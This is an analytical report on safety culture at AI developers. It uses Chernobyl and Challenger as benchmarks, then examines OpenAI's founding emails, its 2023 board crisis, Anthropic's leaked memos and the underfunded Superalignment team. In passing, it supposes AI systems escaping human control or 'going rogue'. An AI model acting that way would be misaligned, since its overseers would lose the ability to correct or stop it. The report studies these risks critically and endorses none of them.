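# Safety culture at AI companies and how seriously each takes catastrophic risk

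## What safety culture is and how to tell whether a company has one

Safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight an organisation's members give to safety when it conflicts with speed, cost or output. Nuclear safety experts coined the term after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and other hazardous industries later adopted it. People now apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable in the world. Several leaders of these companies have said publicly that their technology carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or permanent loss of human control.

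Leaders who say this may still run the company much like any other software firm and mention the danger only in the mission statement. Or they and their staff may internalise the stakes, which means letting the possibility of a civilisation-wide catastrophe change ordinary decisions, for example by testing for longer, postponing a launch or promoting someone else. For most of the year, an outsider would struggle to tell the two kinds of company apart. Older industries have had the same problem for decades, and their methods are the natural place to start.

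### What the nuclear industry meant by it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) created a panel of experts, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, in 1985. The panel's 1986 report on Chernobyl, the first major accident it investigated, introduced the phrase "safety culture" without defining it. The panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues get the attention they deserve, as an overriding priority. The panel later shifted the main blame for the accident from the operators to the reactor's design, but in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) it stood by its general conclusions and still found the safety culture inadequate.

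A definition based on attitudes is hard to apply because nobody can inspect an attitude directly. The panel said that attitudes have tangible effects, and that an assessor should use these to test the attitudes themselves. It also expected managers to respond to its description of a good culture by saying, "But this is what we do already". So the IAEA added an appendix of probing questions and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist.

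The first sign of a safety culture is leadership. Senior managers are supposed to put safety above production schedules when the two conflict, and to do so where staff can see it. The IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002) says that people are "adept at spotting mismatches between fine words and reality". If a supervisor tolerates a shortcut when maintenance is running late, staff learn that the schedule comes before safety.

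Open reporting matters nearly as much, because of near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. They outnumber harmful events by at least ten to one, according to the IAEA, so most of what a plant can learn about its weaknesses comes from them. But employees will report a near miss only if they expect no punishment for themselves or their colleagues. A just culture addresses this by punishing reckless acts but not honest errors or reports of danger. The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its first full theory in 1997. Under a just culture, someone who deliberately breaks a workable procedure can still face discipline, and failing to report errors or dangers is unacceptable.

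The IAEA panel also described five stages in which a good organisation declines. The first is overconfidence after a good record. In the second, complacency, minor events begin and managers postpone improvements. In the third, denial, the events multiply, and managers call each one isolated and reject unwelcome audits. By the fourth, danger, the internal overseers have often gone silent because they are afraid to confront management. The fifth is collapse. The panel wanted organisations to catch the decline in the first two stages, but thought they rarely recognised the early signs.

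### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the fault back to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load, although the design required it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but the contractor, Morton Thiokol, did not believe the test proved there was a serious problem.

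Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in the space shuttle's booster joints, but the second flight, in 1981, came back with a ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered "acceptable" instead of grounding the fleet or redesigning the joint, and they raised it again as later flights came back with more damage. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the Commission that the rings could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, about two and a half times the worst damage seen in that type of joint. A questioner pointed out that earlier flight reviews had relied on a much smaller margin, with a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches against a limit of 0.095.

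The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance. People accept a departure from the standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), her 1996 study attributes the pattern to social, organisational and economic conditions that obscured the warnings, so it can occur without recklessness. In July 1985, after a backup O-ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, came back eroded, Mulloy put a formal launch constraint on later flights, then waived it six times in a row. That December Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, asked his project director to have the O-ring problems closed in the tracking system although the repair was unfinished, and the director sent the request on to NASA. Asked why, Russell told the Commission, "Because I was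 asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering had wanted the problems closed.

The last chance to stop the launch came the night before, when the forecast for lift-off was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 degrees, the lowest temperature at which O-rings had flown. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers left the call to talk privately, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection. Lund explained to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". In a normal review, those who wanted to fly had to prove that they were ready.

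The engineers could not meet that burden. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest for delay, admitted that he could not quantify his fear. Useful data existed, but the managers had looked only at the flights with damaged rings, and the temperatures of those flights showed no pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of twenty launches at 66 degrees or above and on all four at 63 degrees or below.

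The Commission leaned towards blaming bad communication. It found that the most senior officials didn't know about the recent O-ring history or that the engineers still opposed the launch, and would very probably have stopped it had they known. That is a good argument for letting engineers report past their immediate managers. But bad communication doesn't explain the decisions of the managers who did know, and who had spent years learning to regard a burnt seal as normal.

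Challenger also shows the gap between professed values, which an organisation states in its policies, and practised values, which its decisions reveal. NASA professed caution, and its readiness reviews went through four levels of management with signatures along the way. Staff followed this procedure for Challenger, but the paperwork, several inches thick, did not mention the O-ring problem. Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisational culture quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, recommends starting with where conduct contradicts the official values, then finding out what drives the conduct.

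### Why AI is a harder case

Calls to run AI companies like nuclear plants came up around OpenAI in autumn 2026, but the comparison is imperfect, partly because the accident people fear from AI has not happened. Thiokol's engineers could photograph and measure scorched O-rings, whereas an AI researcher worried about loss of human control has to argue from laboratory tests and from incidents that a colleague may regard as ordinary bugs. Boisjoly could not prove his case even with physical evidence, so a company that demands proof of danger before it delays a launch will almost never delay one.

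An AI accident also would not stay on one site. The difference from a nuclear accident is one of degree, since Chernobyl's fallout reached most of mainland Europe, but that fallout came from one reactor in a known place. Software can be in thousands of places at once, and a developer can't recall a model once it has been copied. Most of the risk falls on people outside the company, who have no say in its decisions and no part in its culture.

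For judging companies, the most important difference between AI and industries such as nuclear power is that experts dispute whether the danger is real, while nuclear operators agree that a core can melt. Serious researchers, including Kroll and colleagues, reject the premise. They object to treating AI as a disaster in itself and say that the movement worried about extinction ignores established knowledge in safety science. An executive who agrees with them and builds quickly is not a hypocrite. The company can still fail on safety, but the fair criticism is that it has made too little allowance for being wrong.

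### The companies, and who signed the 2023 statement

The best-known public statement of the belief that AI could cause human extinction is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the organisers confirmed the names by email or personal contact.

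- OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and makes ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed. So did Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and the co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, both signed.
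- Google DeepMind grew from a London start-up that Google bought in 2014, and it builds the Gemini models. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed along with co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim.
- Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Yann LeCun, then the head of its AI research, did not sign, although the two scientists with whom he shared the Turing Award, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did, as noted in IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).
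- xAI is Elon Musk's company and makes the Grok models. Two of its co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are on the list with their xAI titles. Musk announced the company only in July 2023, so they either signed late or had their titles updated.
- The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which came out of a hedge fund, Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group. DeepSeek did not exist when the statement appeared. Chinese academics signed, among them Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

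The first fifty names that the Center for AI Safety displays do not include Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or anyone from the three Chinese companies. The list has some 300 more names, so this is only weak evidence that they are absent from it.

It is unclear how much a signature tells us. Two months earlier, another open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Altman criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observes that the new statement avoided this problem by not calling for a pause at all. Journalists immediately wondered whether the statement was a marketing ploy, as in the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023).

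The suspicion is reasonable, and the idea of a costly signal makes it more precise. A costly signal is an act that is credible evidence of a belief because someone without the belief would not accept the sacrifice it requires. For example, any used-car dealer can say a car is sound, but one who adds a two-year warranty will lose money if the car is bad, so the warranty gives the buyer evidence that the claim alone does not.

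Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten executives who truly fear extinction would sign a one-sentence statement about it, and that six in ten who don't would also sign, for publicity or to appear alongside the other signatories. A signature then multiplies the odds that the signer is sincere by only 1.5. Suppose also that half of the fearful executives would hold back a profitable model for three months, compared with one in twenty of the others. A delay then multiplies the odds by ten. Signatures are therefore weak evidence of sincerity, though this doesn't mean the signatories were insincere. A delay is also much weaker evidence if the company was short of chips that quarter or its lawyers had insisted on it.

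### Four questions to put to every company

Experience from the nuclear industry and the space shuttle program suggests judging a company's safety culture by what its leaders say in public and in private, what it rewards, who can stop a launch, and what happens to people who dissent.

Leaders' words are evidence of a company's safety culture because staff follow their lead. The "tone from the top" is the priority that leaders visibly give to risk in their words and decisions. Private words deserve more weight than public ones, since an executive writing to a co-founder has less reason to try to impress regulators or customers. But people also flatter, recruit and bargain in private, and those who publish private messages, often in a lawsuit, choose which ones to release.

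Pay and promotion are harder to fake, because they cost money and shape who ends up in charge. The IAEA wanted plants to tie incentives to safety performance as well as output, and to consider people's attitudes to safety when selecting and promoting them. Kroll and colleagues use Boeing as an example of what happens otherwise. Under business pressure, they write, the company suppressed much of the safety work around a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8, and fatal accidents followed. At an AI company, it would help to know whether finding a reason not to ship has ever helped anyone's career. Shares complicate this, because employees who own them gain from a successful launch whatever their job.

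An organisation chart is a poor guide to whether a company would stop a launch. The IAEA expects large organisations to have an independent safety unit that reports to senior management, and a frontier developer may well have one. It may also have a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. But Thiokol had something close to a veto on the night before the Challenger launch, since NASA's George Hardy had said he would not launch against its advice, and it gave the veto up within about half an hour. Better evidence is whether anyone has used the power to stop a launch, what was lost as a result, and whether the people who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe. The IAEA also says managers should praise employees who halt work over a reasonable doubt, even if the doubt later turns out to be mistaken.

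How a company treats dissenters is a test of whether it has a just culture. It also bears on the other three questions, because outsiders learn much of what happens inside a company from people who object. If raising a danger ends careers, fewer people will raise one, and leaders will hear less bad news just when they need it. Dismissals and silence are both hard to interpret. A dismissed employee may have been right about the risk and also have broken a legitimate rule, such as one protecting trade secrets, and the company often cannot discuss the case. Silence may mean that staff are content, or that the company has reached the stage of decline at which overseers are afraid to speak.

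### The objection that culture cannot be installed

Safety scientists have long objected to lists of this kind. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety emerges from the way people, machines, incentives and procedures interact, so a system can fail even when every component meets its specification. A company therefore cannot acquire a safety culture just by adding a safety team, a board committee and a published framework. It may end up with what they call symbolic compliance, in which staff perform the rituals of risk management as ends in themselves. The nuclear panel had reached a similar view by 2002, when the IAEA conceded that safety culture "cannot be directly regulated".

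The objection is sound but limited. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend things a company can install, including senior posts for safety staff, critical self-examination after near misses, and incentives for "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical colleagues. The IAEA likewise treats rules and good engineering as prerequisites that an organisation must keep up even after its culture has matured. The absence of such a component is therefore real evidence against a company, while its presence is much weaker evidence in the company's favour until someone has seen it work under pressure.

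This limits what numerical scores of companies can show, because they mostly count what an outsider can verify. Even in older industries, researchers have checked few of the many methods for assessing safety culture against safety records. An outsider can learn more from episodes in which caution conflicted with a company's other interests, such as when a rival was about to release a model, a test produced an unwelcome result, or an employee kept pressing a concern. Such episodes are few, and more of them become public at companies whose staff talk to reporters or whose founders sue one another than at companies that keep their disputes private. A company with more failures on record therefore does not necessarily have a worse culture.

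## What founders and executives wrote in private

Much of what outsiders know about the private views of AI executives comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023, and sued his former partners in 2024 for turning a charity into a business. The two sides put hundreds of pages of emails, text messages and meeting notes into evidence, including the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

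Some readers think these documents show that the founders feared AI could end in catastrophe and started OpenAI for that reason. Others think talk of danger helped the founders recruit scientists who could have earned more elsewhere, and later helped each founder justify a bid for control. Both can be true of the same person, since people often use sincere beliefs to their advantage. The most useful documents are therefore those that are hard to explain under one of these two interpretations.

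### How Musk v. OpenAI ended

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May, the jury decided after about 90 minutes that Musk had sued too late, Gold and Delouya reported in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk replied that nobody had ruled on the merits and said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. An antitrust claim was still unresolved, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

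As Musk said, the verdict did not settle whether the founders had broken their word. The judge came closest to that question in January 2026, when her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (hosted by FindLaw) sent his main claims to trial. A judge at that stage must read the evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial, so the order is not a finding against OpenAI. It is still the best single account of the documents, because it sets out facts that neither side disputed, except where marked.

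### Fear of Google, 2015 and 2016

Altman emailed Musk the idea for OpenAI on 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so he wanted someone other than Google to get there first. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and that researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built, to reduce the conflict of interest. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. These emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which transcribes the court exhibits and OpenAI's own releases.

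The amount of institutional detail in this private exchange suggests that Altman was sincere. But he was writing to Musk, who had long voiced fears about AI, as ABC News noted in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, and he wanted Musk's money and public support. He told Musk in June that this support would help with recruiting. He also suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was running.

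On 8 December, three days before the launch, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening. In both drafts, they promised research for the benefit of humanity, free of any duty to make money, and admitted that the pay was low. Neither draft mentioned catastrophe or a race against Google. Musk reminded Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman had told Musk in November that he wanted to shift the conversation towards humanity winning, which he thought was the best way for the group to become a leading research institution. The public message matched the private one on the non-profit and the shared benefits, but left out the rivalry and most of the fear.

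The founding team's pay was low for the field. Brockman told Musk in February 2016 that each member earned $275,000 plus stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran. That included a $100,000 rise OpenAI gave them the day after the launch, while DeepMind was preparing counteroffers. Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. His refusal is good evidence that something other than salary drew him to OpenAI. It could have been fear of catastrophe, but researchers also take pay cuts for freedom or good colleagues.

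Musk's reply to Brockman about salaries is harder to explain as a pitch. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the same email he told Brockman to pay whatever it took. Brockman already worked for OpenAI and had asked only about compensation, so Musk had little reason to feign fear. But the fear was also a reason to hire faster, and from early on the founders responded to the danger by competing harder.

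Recruitment shaped OpenAI's policy on openness too. In January 2016 Musk forwarded a warning from a critic (name redacted) that publishing AI research might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote back to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He added that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". In March Brockman showed Musk his proposed answers to WIRED magazine's fact-checker. He openly acknowledged in them that OpenAI might one day withhold something dangerous, but the only reason he gave for openness in the meantime was benefit to the world.

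### The quarrel over control, 2017 and 2018

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing. On 12 July Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what OpenAI had to do to be in the business of building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI (2024) later published the list with other emails. Its four items were the best results in the field every year, about eight times as many chips, more staff, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage"; it did not include safety research.

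To raise that much money, the founders had to bring in investors, and then decide who would be in charge. In mid-September Musk proposed to Sutskever that he himself would appoint four of the first seven directors and "unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he expected his share of the votes to fall to about a quarter as the board grew. At least for the first years, these private terms contradicted what he had said in a reply drafted for The New York Times in April 2016, that the founders created OpenAI so that AI's power would be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

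On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman emailed their objections to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk's terms gave him a path to absolute control of AGI, and that a goal of OpenAI was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They told Altman that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had not challenged Musk's control earlier because the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying and to keeping it a non-profit.

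The second reading doesn't explain this email well if it treats the danger purely as a sales pitch. The two men were confronting their largest donor, and they lost his regular donations as a result. But Brockman's notes from the same month, quoted in the judge's January order, give another motive. He wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both the others' ability to choose and "the economics". So resisting an AGI dictator also protected Brockman's own prospects. OpenAI's founding documents said it was not organised for any person's private gain. At the trial Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). In his deposition he had called becoming a billionaire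 a secondary motive that "definitely mattered" (extracts in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*, 2026).

The November notes did OpenAI the most damage. Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted to continue as a non-profit. On 6 November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. He wrote that if they converted within three months of saying they were committed to the non-profit, "then it was a lie". After a meeting with Musk, he added that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him.

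OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) with longer extracts and a different interpretation. It says that Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for a time, that they never accepted, and that Brockman was working out how to avoid making a false promise. The longer extracts give this some support, because straight after the line about a lie Brockman drafted a more honest statement, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. OpenAI also says that Musk and his staff already knew they preferred a for-profit. This weakens the charge that Brockman was planning a theft, but it does not explain away his admission, in the same notes, that Musk could "correctly" say they had not been honest with him in the end.

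The published parts of Brockman's journal hardly mention catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that he gave it little thought, since both sides chose the passages for a case about charity and profit. In notes of a call that September, Sutskever did suggest defining the mission as minimising "ex risk", short for existential risk, by building friendly AGI. On the same call, Musk said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground in a change of structure.

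In an email to Musk, Sutskever and Altman on 31 January 2018, Brockman recommended safety work partly to protect OpenAI's reputation and partly because of the risk of human extinction. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", he wrote. His ways to keep it included trying their best to remain a non-profit and putting increasing effort into safety instead of offering a fig leaf, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also thought that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, while growing from about 40 people to 900.

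The fear in these documents looks sincere on balance, especially in Musk's outburst about DeepMind and the confrontation over his control. But it did not settle what the founders should do, because anyone who fears AGI in the wrong hands has a reason to want it in his own. Altman used this argument against Google, Musk against DeepMind, and Sutskever and Brockman against Musk. Their fear gave none of them a reason to hold back, and the commitments they came to regard as temporary, to openness and to a pure non-profit, were the ones that made it harder to raise money.

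### What Altman told Microsoft

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its researchers could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

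A year later OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that would cap investors' returns and put the mission ahead of them. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement, which said investors understood they should "never expect a profit". An OpenAI witness later testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion", and that the non-profit would share in what remained only after investors had reached the cap. The public description accurately mentioned a cap, but readers would probably not have guessed its size.

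Of all the documents about OpenAI's structure, two from Altman in 2022 bear most directly on who could stop a launch. In February he sent Microsoft plans for another restructuring, and one objective was to remove the non-profit from formal control. His stated reason was to reduce the legal risk that the charity would improperly benefit private parties. But in October he drafted a message to Musk that defended the existing structure, saying it let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. That safeguard relied on the control he had proposed to remove. The non-profit kept control when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

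### Testimony about Altman's candour

A board that depends on its chief executive for information can stop a launch only if he tells it the truth. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and soon reinstated him, and some of their private reasons came out in the lawsuit. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove him, testified to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

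Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the board. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirms that he sent it to the independent directors. Reuters reported that he said at trial he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", and had been thinking about removing Altman for at least that long. He also called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

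On that timetable, Sutskever already wanted Altman removed in May 2023, when both men signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. OpenAI's chief scientist privately thought the chief executive's conduct was making safe AGI less likely, though the company's leaders publicly agreed about the danger. But the testimony is an accusation from colleagues who had fallen out with Altman. Sutskever backed down within days of Altman's removal, signed a letter supporting his return, and later said he regretted his part.

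### Two leaked messages from Anthropic's chief executive

No lawsuit has made Anthropic's internal files public in the same way, so there is much less evidence about its leaders. In July 2025 Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he acknowledged the money would "enrich dictators". He also wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He had previously argued in public that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The American Bazaar, citing earlier reporting by CNBC, added that Anthropic had once turned down Saudi money.

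The decision is hard to reconcile with the company's public statements, and Amodei did not pretend otherwise. He told staff that he wished the company were not in this position. Like Altman in 2015, he reasoned that staying competitive at the frontier justified a step he would rather not have taken. The message does not establish his motive, because the same reasoning could come from a sincere belief that a careful company has to stay at the frontier or mainly from a desire for the company to grow.

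The other message is a leaked memo that Amodei wrote in early March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. In it he called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", Fortune (2026) reported. He then apologised publicly for the tone, saying he had written the memo within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". His critics pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's position.

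The apology may be tactful, but it also reflects a fair objection to trusting private words over public ones. People exaggerate when they are angry, and a considered public statement can be closer to what they believe. Brockman deserves the same allowance because he was using his notes to think things through. A message to a whole company is also barely private. Amodei had to persuade employees and must have known that one of them might pass it on.

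### Whose private words become public

Musk's lawyers quoted the most damaging lines from Brockman's journal. OpenAI accused them of cherry-picking and responded with longer passages, which also contain an omission. OpenAI had also quoted selectively when it first released emails in March 2024. The main text of its post (OpenAI, 2024) quoted Sutskever's remark about becoming less open but stopped just before the words about recruitment. Many of the published emails also have whole lines blacked out.

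Judges also exclude evidence for reasons unrelated to the history of AI safety. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) let Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Musk's expert witness, testify about AI's risks and the incentives to race. It excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, because he had drawn on extinction probabilities that he did not adopt as his own. Jurors also could not see a former OpenAI executive's May 2024 posts about why he left, and OpenAI could not tell them that a prominent law firm had investigated Altman's dismissal. Two days before the trial, Musk texted Brockman about a settlement, then threatened to make him and Altman "the most hated men in America". According to The Next Web, that exchange was also inadmissible, although Brockman's journal was admissible.

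Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because only some companies face lawsuits. If one private message in a thousand contradicts the public line at every company, lawyers who search 50,000 messages at one of them will find about fifty, while outsiders will find none at an equally honest company that nobody has sued. Leaders of other companies appear in this record mostly by accident. For example, the trial exposed texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. Most of the record's evidence about DeepMind's intentions comes from people who were trying to beat it.

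The frankest exchanges are also old. They date from 2015 to 2018, when OpenAI had a few dozen employees and no product like ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of why the founders started the company than of how it now decides to launch a model. Equally frank evidence from later years may never appear. After seeing a lawyer question Brockman about a line he wrote to himself nine years earlier, many AI executives will probably write less down.

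## OpenAI's board and safety teams, 2023 to August 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI had about 770 employees. By August 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a recent share buyback had valued it at $852 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Between those dates, its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive and lost the fight that followed. The company also dissolved three teams that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and reportedly a fourth. OpenAI had created the board and these teams for times when caution would cost it money, so what happened to them is better evidence of its priorities than anything its founders wrote in 2015.

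### The non-profit's power over the company

When OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the original charity kept control of it. The charity's directors had a duty to its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and investors had no vote. Only a minority of the directors could hold shares in the subsidiary. The board could dismiss the chief executive at any time. It alone would decide when OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft's licence to the company's technology did not cover AGI.

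Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had joined OpenAI partly because it was a non-profit, was worried when he first heard about the subsidiary. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes him explaining that he changed his mind because the company had taken many steps to protect the mission and many of his colleagues had already raised the same concern. Their concern reassured him because "ultimately this is a matter of culture". He was right that the structure would depend on the staff, nearly all of whom sided against the board four years later.

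### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman as its chairman. Its public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. At the time, employees had only that vague sentence to explain the dismissal. Two of the directors have since testified about his honesty.

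Within days, more than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them had money at stake, because employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and no buyer would pay that price for a company without its staff.

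Some staff probably signed the letter out of loyalty, or because everyone around them was signing, so it doesn't show that they simply chose money over safety. Brundage, who became OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, was among the earliest to sign, and Obsolete spoke to at least one signatory who changed their mind after more information came out. The letter is much better evidence of the limits of the board's power. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run an AI company if its researchers left for Microsoft.

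Altman returned within five days. Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had all voted to remove him, left the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit the following April. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the loss of three directors focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal" for him.

OpenAI hired a law firm to review Altman's dismissal. In its March 2024 summary of the findings, the company attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and said it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Still, later boards will remember that the directors who believed Altman was misleading them acted on that belief and lost their seats.

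### Superalignment and its fifth of the computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the crisis. It gave Sutskever and Jan Leike, a long-serving alignment researcher, four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution for preventing such a system from "going rogue", and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, the processing power of specialised chips, is the scarcest resource at an AI company, so the pledge seemed to show that OpenAI was serious about the problem.

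OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only what the company had "secured to date" in July 2023, and the total kept growing. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total after three years.

OpenAI did not deliver even that, according to six people familiar with the team who were interviewed for Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said that the team's quarterly budgets gave it far less, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised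 billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20%, one of Kahn's sources said. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI was still on schedule when it dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Altman said that summer that the 20% was for safety work across the whole company. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the new team and promised the computing power "to this effort" in the same sentence. However the 20% is counted, the refused requests reflect badly on the company, because they show that it turned the team down when other projects needed the same chips.

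Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that the dispute had reached "a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He urged his colleagues to act "with the gravitas appropriate" to what they were building.

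Five of Kahn's sources backed Leike and said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis. A sixth said it had been there from the start. Sutskever, who had protected the team, never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the sources thought nobody else on the team had the standing to win an argument over chips.

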